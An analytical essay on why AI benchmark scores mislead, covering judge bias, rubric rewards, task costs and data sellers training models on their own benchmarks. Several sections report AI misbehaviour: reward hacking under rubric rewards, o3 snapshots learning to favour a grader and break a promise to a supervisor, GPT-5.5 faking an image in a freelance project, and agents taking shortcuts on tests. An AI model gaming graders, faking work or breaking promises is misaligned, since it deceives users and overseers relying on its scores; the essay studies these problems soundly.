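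The smallest students showed the largest effects, perhaps because small models learn little from their teachers beyond such surface features. The effect may therefore be weaker in the far larger models on leaderboards. There is little evidence from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues treat as students of GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but with only three models the difference could easily be chance.

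### Checking judges against something else

To find out which judge is biased, researchers need a standard from outside the group of judges. Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4 through its training data. GPT-4 made mistakes both for and against the related model, but its error rate was 17.8 points higher for mistakes in that model's favour. If we accept the human verdicts as correct, this is evidence that GPT-4 in particular is biased, which the Mistral experiment couldn't provide.

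*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse a judge's bias with the quality of the answers. Models from four families judged one another's answers. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so this comparison exaggerated Qwen's bias and hid Yi's. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each showed a bias of 7.6 points, and the average for all four families was 6.7. Taking human verdicts on the answers into account didn't reduce the effect.

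One explanation is familiarity. On average, each word or part of a word was about twice as predictable to a judge in its own family's text as in other families' text, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. A student trained on a judge's answers would presumably produce text that is predictable to that judge. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found only a weak link between predictability and self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Self-preference was more strongly linked to answer length and to the judge's ability to recognise its own work.

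Awuni and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs, so they showed every pair in both orders. Bansal and Maini don't describe how they ordered the answers. If the answer from the model trained with GPT-4o always came first, and GPT-4o was more biased than Claude toward the first answer, the result would look just like a shared preference.

### Does writing the questions give an advantage?

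In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) tested whether models do better on questions written by related models. Each question is about whether a version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement, for example whether version 1.0.5 counts as later than version 1, which it doesn't under some package managers' rules. Of the 240 questions, 60 come from official test suites, and a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each wrote 60. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independently written programs to work out the correct ones.

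None of the six models tested did significantly better on its own family's questions than on those from the other two families. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, scoring 84.4% on its own family's questions and 74.4% on the others, but a gap of that size could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the only significant difference, and it did worse on Gemini's questions (70.0%) than on the others (83.9%).

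With only 60 questions on one side and 120 on the other, a gap has to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of 10 points. The comparison also mixes favouritism with question difficulty, much as the naive comparison of Qwen and Yi mixed bias with quality. If Gemini's questions were the hardest, Gemini would do badly on its own set, and the other models would seem to do well on theirs.

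*SemVerBench* and the work on preference leakage test different things, so they don't contradict each other. Chen and Liu didn't train any model on the question writers' material, and programs rather than judges decided which answers were right, so a judge's taste couldn't affect the scores. The result is some evidence, though not strong, that writing the questions gives little advantage when the answers are beyond dispute.

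### Do rubrics remove the judge's taste?

Few professional tasks have answers that a program can work out. Rubrics are meant to help by replacing one overall impression with many narrow decisions, but those decisions still leave a good deal of room for taste. Pombal and colleagues first asked twelve judge models to apply criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a particular test. They then counted how often each model passed an answer that had failed.

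When judging code, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed answers 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5's ratio could be high partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but among answers of similar difficulty it was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and zero in the easiest. GPT-5 judged 97% of code answers correctly, so these ratios compare rare errors that may not change a score much. When the models judged whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

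The effect on scores is easier to see in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-5 gave itself over 4 points out of 100 more than the majority verdict of five judge models did, after adjusting for each judge's general strictness. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points, while the Llama models showed no self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that removing the rubric made almost no difference to self-preference on medical answers. With a rubric, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than other judges did, and without one, 1.26 positions higher.

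### Rubrics as both reward and test

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Scale AI for training models with rubrics. GPT-4o used reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions. A small Qwen model then attempted each question 16 times, GPT-4o-mini scored the attempts against the rubric, and the researchers used those scores as rewards to train the Qwen model by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another copy using marks from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric.

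On HealthBench, the best version of the rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than this comparison model. GPT-4o-mini again both set the training rewards and graded the test. The shared judge can't easily explain the 31% gap, since the comparison model was also trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge, but it could have inflated both models' gains over the original Qwen model. The rubric-trained model had a further advantage on HealthBench because it had been trained to meet lists of criteria.

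Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on science questions and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test where a judge's taste has almost no effect on the score. The rubric method's advantage was 7%, so at least some of what a model learns from rubrics must be useful outside rubric-based tests. The difference between 31% and 7% can't be used to measure the effect of a judge's taste, because the two figures come from different models and subjects.

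In another experiment, the researchers split HealthBench, training on 3,500 of its conversations and testing on 1,000 others. Training with the physicians' criteria gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 23.9% for training with plain marks out of ten. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar split, with 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. Splitting the benchmark keeps the test conversations out of the training data, but the criteria in both parts come from the same pool of physicians. If those physicians tend to reward a reminder to see a doctor, for example, a model can learn to include one during training and earn points for it in the test.

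### What graders outside the training found

A later study from Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used graders that were not involved in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues again trained small Qwen models on medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and, in others, GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more to run. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

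At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge of medical answers, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same sorts of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

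Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both reward and testing. Their gains may still be real. In the later study, the medical model trained under GPT-4o-mini did improve on HealthBench at first, then lost a quarter of its gain while its training reward kept rising. A developer that looked only at the training judge's scores would have kept training the model.

The rubrics caused problems even with the better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model before and after training under GPT-OSS-120B. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the version from before training on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less factually correct (−0.85).

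The researchers suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A model can satisfy such a rubric by writing more, and the answers became longer and contained more false claims during training.

The panel members are also language models and have their own biases. But judge models tend to favour long answers, so that bias can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones. The study's main weaknesses are that it used small models and only one training run for each set-up. Still, if a benchmark takes its rubrics from the same source as the training, replacing the judge removes only part of the problem, because the panel itself rewarded the worse answers when it followed the rubric.

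### Learning to please graders in general

The models in these experiments could learn a judge's preferences without any concept of a judge. Reinforcement learning may also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader will reward and producing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3. The habit is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants.

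The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore created a conflict between what a grader rewards and what the company's leadership wants. They took four snapshots of o3 from a single training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader at OpenAI that rewards single quotation marks in code and a leadership that wants double ones. For another copy, the documents swapped these preferences. If the two copies then use different quotation marks in their code, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

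On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed much less over the training run. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The habit also affected honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but then can finish the job only by using it. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the job and a leadership that wants honesty, the latest snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the job finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For the earliest snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.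 The latest snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly because of the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

The result from Højmark and colleagues suggests another way for coupling to raise scores, although they didn't study benchmark scores or data sellers, and the snapshots aren't the version of o3 that OpenAI released. A model trained in one seller's environments has had thousands of chances to learn what that seller's graders reward, and its predictions about the grader are most likely to be right on the seller's own benchmark. Switching to a different grader would help less with such a model than with one that had only learned a style, because the first model may also be able to predict what the new grader rewards.

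## Why do benchmarks drift towards tasks that are cheap to make and grade?

In the office example, a data seller filled its benchmark with complete expense claims because they were the easiest to produce and grade. Real producers have the same reason to favour such tasks. Somebody has to find each piece of work, build a setting for it, write a grader, check the result and replace the task once models can solve it. Some kinds of work are so expensive at one of these stages that producers leave them out of the benchmark.

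### From a piece of work to a test task

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in unusual detail what they left out when turning real freelance projects into a benchmark. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped tutoring because it needs a client to talk to, project management because it needs a team, and search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. They also dropped most legal work, because it contains personal information, and desktop software, because evaluators couldn't open it in a web browser. None of these reasons relates to how much clients need the work. The researchers then collected 550 projects and kept 240, from 23 categories.

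Programs can do much of the work of choosing coding tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the makers of the coding benchmark SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and ended with 21,336 tasks. Among other conditions, a change had to come with automated tests, which are then used for grading. A fix without tests can't become a task this way, however useful it was.

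Tasks based on office work need a simulated office. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website at about $20,000, and one person told Barber and Denain of figures around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a producer saves money by setting many similar tasks in the same copy. Over 200 tasks, the simple website adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. The office's type C questions, about cases the travel policy doesn't cover, don't suit this approach well because a realistic one needs a record of past decisions and a manager the model can ask.

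The need to grade tasks narrows the choice further. A founder told Barber and Denain that AI labs concentrate on what is valuable and what is quantifiable, and that office workflows are perfect for both. But much valuable work is hard to quantify. Mazeika and colleagues tried writing a rubric for each freelance project and found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, so they used human judges instead. A producer that insisted on automatic grading would have had to leave such projects out or accept wrong grades.

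A task also has to be possible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least occasionally, for example once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never does, the task may be broken, and the seller can rule this out only by having a second expert solve it without seeing the answer. Dropping the task is cheaper, so this requirement probably removes some of the hardest tasks. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality was hard.

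Finally, tasks become less useful as models improve. One interviewee suggested discarding a training task once a model solves it about 70% of the time. The producer then has to pay most of the cost again for a replacement, but not the cost of the setting, because developers buy a copied website once and reuse it for later models, according to Kourabi and Patel. A new task is cheaper in an old setting than in a new one, which gives the producer another reason to stay with the work it already covers.

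### What a million dollars buys

In the talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner, who works for the data seller Surge, estimated the cost of a hypothetical, demanding coding benchmark. He assumed 1,000 tasks that each take a software engineer 60 hours to create. An engineer who costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $250 an hour, so each task would cost $15,000 and the whole set $15 million. Each year, replacing a third of the tasks would cost another $5 million.

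Surge benefits if customers believe that good tasks are expensive, so the estimate may be too high. Barber and Denain did hear of prices of $20,000 for especially complex software tasks, so it isn't absurd, but such prices are rare. Most training tasks sell for $200 to $2,000.

Suppose an organiser has $1 million to spend on tasks and the tested model succeeds on half of them. The 95% margin of error, in percentage points, is

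margin = 196 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of tasks.

| Price per task | Number of tasks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | about 67 | ±12.0 points |
| $2,000 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| $200 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

(The two lower prices are what sellers charge for training tasks, which may be less than a task cost to make if several customers license it.)

Tests with fewer tasks are more likely to rank models in the wrong order. If two models have true success rates of 45% and 55%, and their successes are independent, a test with 67 tasks ranks them in the wrong order about one time in eight. With 500 tasks, this happens less than one time in a thousand.

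The margin of error covers only the luck of which tasks the organiser draws. If they come from the wrong kind of work, buying more of them doesn't help. In the office example, the trained model scored 70.2 on the seller's mix of tasks, while its usefulness to the office was 52.8. With 500 tasks from the seller's mix, the organiser would expect a score of about 70 with a margin of 4 points, which is far above the true figure. With 67 tasks from the office's real mix, the expected score would be about 53 with a margin of 12 points, a wider range but one centred near the true figure. Readers who see both results would probably trust the one with the smaller margin.

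In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, again fell short of the standard expected of an employee. With 11 tasks, the margin of error at a score of 50% would be about 30 points, so such a test can show that every model falls well short but can hardly rank them.

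Buyers of training tasks have a reason to avoid the cheapest ones. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds training environments, that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. At that rate, a developer that trains on a useless $200 task wastes twelve times the task's price in computing. An outside organisation that publishes a benchmark doesn't pay for that computing, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid cheap tasks.

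### Shortcuts and what they cost

Heiner lists the usual ways of saving money alongside the problems they cause. Public material is free, but models may have seen it in training. Anyone who makes training tasks can also use it. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the code-sharing website where SWE-rebench also got its tasks.

Having a model write the tasks is also cheap, but Heiner considers it circular. A benchmark should measure progress beyond current models, and tasks written by those models are likely to stay within what they already know. The objection is weaker where a program can check the task itself. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method that includes having a language model insert bugs into working software. It keeps only bugs that make at least one existing test fail, so every task contains a real bug, whoever wrote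 it. This check works only for software that already has tests.

Producers may also get model-written tasks without asking for them. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was difficult to make sure contractors weren't using language models to do the work. Cheap labour makes this harder to notice, because people without the relevant expertise can't tell a realistic problem from a plausible imitation. Heiner says that some files in APEX, Mercor's benchmark, contradict the expected answers.

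Cloned websites have a similar weakness. A researcher at an AI lab said there were good reasons to use them, but that most people have a model write the copy, and the result is buggy and not useful for training. A model trained on such a copy may learn to work around faults that the real website doesn't have. If the same copy is also used as a test, working around those faults raises the model's score.

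The cheapest grader is a short program that checks for something mechanical. IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, uses such programs, and developers often report its scores when releasing a model. Typical instructions are to avoid all commas or to use the letter T at most once. A program can check these reliably, but few users ask for them, so the score is useful only if the skill carries over to ordinary requests. Heiner found IFEval instructions that contradict each other, such as repeating a text word for word and also translating it into Hindi. For one story-writing task, the program checks only that the capital letter I appears no more than once, so a model can pass by using a Cyrillic letter that looks identical or by not writing a story.

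Mechanical checks can also make a good model look bad. Heiner gives an example from AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows. The grader for one task accepts a phone number in only one format, which the instructions don't specify. Two Anthropic models, Haiku and the much stronger Fable, both score 20% on this task. Heiner says Fable actually gets it right 80% of the time but often writes the number in another format. The cheap grader therefore hides most of the difference between the two models on this task.

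Maths tasks involve hardly any of this expense. A problem with a definite answer needs no simulated office, and a program can often grade it. This is one reason maths and coding were the first subjects developers used for large-scale reinforcement learning. But a founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks, though easy to create, don't transfer as well to other abilities, and someone else thought demand for them might be shrinking. If these two people's impressions are right, the low cost drew developers towards maths at first, but some buyers have since noticed that it improves other abilities less.

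### The simplest way to a higher score

Shashwat Goel (shash42), in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score, whatever its name suggests. Developers will look for that way, and training will push models towards it. Goel gives two reasons why this often differs from the ability the benchmark is named after. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to collect and fast to check automatically, which usually cover only a narrow part of the ability. They also contain shortcuts, strategies that raise the score without requiring the ability.

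Goel is less bothered by a benchmark's narrowness than by shortcuts that nobody has noticed, because organisers could deal with narrowness by naming their benchmarks more accurately, for example "expense claims with complete receipts". Goel sees narrowness as a practical compromise. The example Goel gives of an unnoticed shortcut is MMMU Pro, a set of questions about images, where at least half of the questions can be answered correctly without the images.

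A limited budget can create a shortcut, as it does in PostTrainBench. This benchmark is meant to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, and it gives an AI agent ten hours and a single processor to train small language models for particular tests. Reinforcement learning is difficult within those limits. It is easier to find a stronger model's solutions online and train the small model to imitate them, and the two best agents did this in most runs when Goel was writing. Scores therefore depend heavily on finding the right solutions to copy. A developer whose own model is the strongest has no stronger model to copy from, so success with this strategy is weak evidence about self-improvement at the frontier.

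Goel also criticises the common practice of making a benchmark hard by keeping only the questions that a leading model gets wrong. Suppose the model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the organiser keeps the other 300. That model starts at 0% on the benchmark. A second, equally good model would also have answered 700 of the original questions correctly. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it gets 70% of the remaining questions right, or 210 of 300. The best score rises from 0% to 70% although ability hasn't improved.

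As Goel points out, real models tend to fail on the same questions, so a more realistic case might have 600 questions that both models always get right, 200 that both always get wrong, and 200 on which each has an even chance. Each model again averages 700 correct answers. The first model fails the 200 impossible questions and about 100 of the uncertain ones, so the organiser keeps about 300. The second model gets about 50 of those right and scores about 17%. The first model would also score about 17% on a retake, because its 0% was partly bad luck.

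The filter also changes what the benchmark contains. It keeps questions that a model failed, whether they require expertise, are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the makers of APEX-Agents used language models to make tasks harder. They could not tell how far this made the tasks less like actual work. Goel recommends finding out why the remaining questions are harder, since progress on the benchmark will mostly be progress on whatever makes them harder.

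### When one production line fills both sets

Drift can happen to any benchmark, but it is harder to notice when the same seller makes both the benchmark and the training tasks. Separate sellers may have different blind spots. If the benchmark's maker leaves out type C because it is expensive to grade, the other seller might still include it in training for its own reasons. If the benchmark includes type C but the training leaves it out, the model does badly on those questions and the developer orders more training tasks of that type.

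If one seller makes both the test and the training data, the same prices and graders exclude type C questions from both. The model never practises these questions, and the test doesn't show that it can't answer them. When the developer orders data to fix the failures that the test does show, it gets more questions of types A and B.

In the office example, type C made up 10% of the seller's benchmark, and the benchmark overstated the improvement by 17.4 points. Suppose the seller now drops type C from both sets to save money and gives its share to type A, making the mix 80/20/0. Accuracy still reaches 80% on A and 50% on B, but stays at 40% on C. The benchmark score is then 74.0 and usefulness is 52.0, a gap of 22.0 points. The score is almost four points higher than on the earlier benchmark, but the office is slightly worse off.

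Training tasks and benchmarks share experts as well as environments. Kourabi and Patel report that the contracted professionals who design training tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the rewards are the sort of experts who would help build evaluations like GDPval. Benchmark makers that aren't AI developers also depend on specialists. According to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's analysis, made the 206 tasks of its new benchmark with 14 "specialized data partners".

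The claim that this sharing produces common blind spots is an inference from how the tasks are made. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare a seller's training catalogue and benchmark with a record of the work users do, and repeat the comparison over several years. Outsiders would struggle to get the catalogue.

Mazeika and colleagues measured the mix of work in several benchmarks at one point in time. They found that earlier benchmarks concentrated far more on software, and on research and writing, than Upwork's categories do. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they counted Upwork's category names rather than its jobs, which they acknowledge are more skewed towards software. The finding also doesn't show that low cost caused the concentration, since developers have many other reasons to care about code.

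Some buyers are moving away from tasks that are cheap to make and grade. Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on photography, music and design, and say that labs want a wider range of tasks as well as more of them. One founder cited by Barber and Denain had seen coding environments expand from single repairs towards a programmer's whole working set-up, including project-management software and a code editor. Developers that earn money from customers have a reason to care what those customers need, which limits how far the training tasks can drift. This limits benchmarks less, because a high score is useful in advertising even if the model later disappoints customers.

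### A benchmark made from real projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues built from freelance work, is a counterexample to much of this. Its projects, which took the freelancers 29 hours on average, include animating a product video, designing a flat's interior and building a small computer game. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

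Most of these projects come from paid work, but they were cheap to acquire because a client had usually paid for the work already. Freelancers received an average of $41 for each sample of past work. At that average, 550 samples would cost $22,550, or $94 for each of the 240 projects that survived. This excludes the staff time spent reviewing and cleaning them, which must have been considerable. Even so, it is far below Heiner's $15,000, which suggests that relevant tasks needn't be expensive if somebody has already done the work. Brand and Burnham caution that such a low payment may not have given the freelancers enough reason to supply realistic tasks.

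Testing a model is the expensive part of the Remote Labor Index. Three people judge each result and take an average of 11.4 minutes each, which comes to about 137 hours for 240 projects. Running the model also costs money. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in the tests published in July 2026, each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. If a model used its whole budget every time, a full test would cost $12,000 or $36,000 before judging. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says that human judging is slow and expensive, which makes frequent testing difficult. A developer that wants a score after every small change to its model will therefore use a cheaper benchmark.

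The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The centre adjusted the agent's strictness until its average verdict on four earlier models matched the human one. On two newer models it was much too generous:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

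The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated how much of the work these two models could do by a factor of two or three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model and looking at the shapes. The centre thinks the automated judge fails because it is bad at operating professional software, which is also why models fail at the projects themselves. If so, the judge is least reliable on the work that is hardest for models.

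Although people judge the work in the index, practical limits still affect which projects it includes. Brand and Burnham explain that evaluators must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean heavily towards video, 3D models and graphics. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded most writing, partly because models could already do much of it. The index may therefore understate a model's usefulness to a client who wants reports, just as a benchmark of reports overstates its usefulness to an architect.

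The index isn't independent of the data business either. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, made it with Scale AI, and Scale's research division runs the human evaluations. Scale is a smaller supplier than it used to be. Kourabi and Patel report that several AI labs mostly stopped buying from it after Meta took over much of the company, though it keeps some data contracts. Also, 230 of the index's 240 projects are held back. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, part of a series of benchmark reviews, gives the index the verdict "Not enough info".

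Scores have risen very quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the last figure, as does a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which takes it from the index's ranking of 10 November. According to Scale Labs, the next-best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%, a difference of one project.

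Part of the increase comes from a better test setup. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. Nobody has published how much of the increase this explains, but it can't explain all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with an earlier round of improvements, and the three models tested in July had widely different scores although they all had the better setup.

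Models have improved a great deal at work that is expensive to grade and that earlier benchmarks mostly left out, so the drift towards cheap tasks evidently hasn't confined progress to those tasks. Some of the gain could still come from training on the test task, since developers now buy more design and music tasks and anyone can hire freelancers on Upwork. But a model that learns to produce videos and floor plans a client would accept has learned something clients pay for, which is much less certain when a model learns to avoid commas.

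## When does climbing one's own benchmark stop measuring progress?

Developers raise benchmark scores on purpose. In a report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes its development process as "a hill-climbing machine for rapid improvement." Hill-climbing is ordinary engineering, and it works as long as the changes that raise the score also make the model better at the work. A company that sells training data and has its own benchmark influences both the score and the data that developers use to raise it.

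### The loop, step by step

For expense claims, the loop might run like this:

1. A seller publishes a benchmark on which the best models score 25%.
2. The seller reads the failed attempts and finds that models often overlook hotel nights above the policy's limit.
3. The seller's accountants write several hundred training claims with expensive hotel nights in them.
4. A developer buys the claims and trains a model on them.
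5. The seller tests the new model on the same benchmark and announces a score of 45%.
6. When models get close to 100%, the same accountants write a harder version, and the loop starts again.

Mercor has described much of this loop in its own publications. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) explains that quick feedback from training runs let experts' effort go "toward concrete gaps" instead of being spread evenly. A month later, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) called training models a vital part of Mercor's business, partly because it drives the analysis of why models fail. While preparing a later training run, Mercor found improvements to make to the benchmark, which it plans to publish as version 1.1.

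Each step is sensible by itself, but the refresh is the weak point because the same accountants write the new version. Refreshing the test makes leaked answers useless and leaves room for scores to rise again. But the new version repeats the accountants' idea of what an expense claim looks like, which any model trained on their claims has already learned.

The seller can profit from this without favouring any client. Developers learn from a low score on a respected benchmark that their models lack something, and the seller has the data to supply it. A higher score after training then advertises the data. The seller therefore has an incentive to publish tests that show a large gap its own data can close. A gap that training doesn't close would be worth less to the seller, even if it mattered more to users.

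### From 5% to 25% on Mercor's own test

In June 2026, Mercor (2026) reported that the startup Trajectory Labs had applied its training algorithm, SDPO++, to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's pass rate on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of office tasks, rose from 5% to 25%, and Mercor said it was still rising.

The benchmark's dataset page, Mercor's *APEX-Agents*, lists the untrained model's score as 4.7%, which confirms the starting point. Luck can't explain the rise, because 25% of the benchmark's 480 tasks would be 120 passes, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

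It is much less clear what the model learned. Mercor described the training material only as "real production data" and referred readers to Trajectory's blog post for more. The announcement doesn't list the training tasks, the held-out tasks or any change in scores on other tests. These omissions matter because Mercor had released all 480 tasks in January, with their rubrics and model answers (*APEX-Agents*, 2026). Nothing suggests that Trajectory trained on them, but outsiders can't rule it out from the announcement.

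Trajectory's founder, Ronak Malde, explained this type of training in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). The model attempts a task once. A copy of the model then receives a hint about the task and evaluates the attempt word by word, and training moves the original model towards the copy's choices. Malde warned that hints can leak, as in one example where the hint revealed that the answer was 000 and the model worked backwards from it. If hints for a benchmark task came from its author's rubric, the model would learn that author's criteria in more detail than it could from a single reward. Malde also claimed that the method beat reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents, but gave neither the score nor the details of the comparison.

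Trajectory gave more detail about a similar project with Harvey, a legal software company with its own benchmark. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra met every criterion on 0% of the benchmark's held-out tasks before training and 5.8% after. The training tasks also came from Harvey.

### What Mercor's better-documented runs show

Mercor has published three other results of this kind, all with more detail:

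| Published in 2026 | Model | Training tasks | Result on APEX-Agents | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GLM 4.6 | 874 | nearly doubled from 3.8% | none reported |
| February | GLM 4.7 | almost 2,000 | 26.6% in corporate law | no significant change on two |
| June | GPT-OSS-120B | not specified | 5% to 25% | none in the announcement |
| September | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,928 | 16.1% to 27.3% | one up, two unchanged |

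Mercor's September report, *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), is the most useful because Mercor released the training script, the trained models and records of their test attempts. The 1,928 training tasks cover consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Mercor says they have "the same shape as the public benchmark" but share none of its prompts or simulated companies. It concludes that there is no contamination, which is probably right, but this is still a clear case of training on the test task.

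Some of what the models learned was useful elsewhere. When Mercor replaced its own tools with OpenCode, a quite different set of tools that works through code, the models kept most of their gain on APEX-Agents. Their scores also rose on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working by typing commands into a computer, but didn't change significantly on GPQA or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Most likely, the models got better at handling files and tools over a long task. It is unknown how much better they got at a banker's or lawyer's actual work, because the tasks and rubrics on which they gained most came from the same supplier as the training data.

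The report also shows how a test set can influence a model that never trains on it. Mercor tested training settings on a smaller model, scored each version on the 480 benchmark tasks, and used the combination it trusted most for the large model. Any setting that happened to suit those tasks could carry over. The effect was probably small, because Mercor averaged three test runs per version and used the large model's final checkpoint instead of searching for the best one. In January, its partner had used a cleaner method, holding out some of the training data to check for overfitting.

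Repairs to the test setup can also raise scores. Mercor raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% before any training by fixing faulty tools and adding missing software. A developer that compared a new score with one from before such repairs would mistake those 6 percentage points for improved ability.

Other sellers have measured their data on tests they don't own, which is stronger evidence. Surge AI trained a Qwen model on office tasks that involved no coding and reports gains on outside benchmarks for tool use and software engineering. In *How we achieved a net win-loss margin of +21.4% on GDPval*, Michael E. and Spencer M. of AfterQuery, another seller, trained a small Nvidia model on the company's office tasks and raised its average score on OpenAI's GDPval by 5.1 points. A larger model also served as the teacher, so the gain can't be credited to the tasks alone.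 Both companies profit from such results and could have chosen which ones to publish.

### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks developers routinely build training material close to benchmarks. In December 2025, he wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* of a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks". He argues that almost every benchmark has a way of checking answers automatically, and anything a program can check can also serve as a reward in training. Willison (2025) quotes the passage of the review in which Karpathy describes training against such rewards as a major new stage of model development that year.

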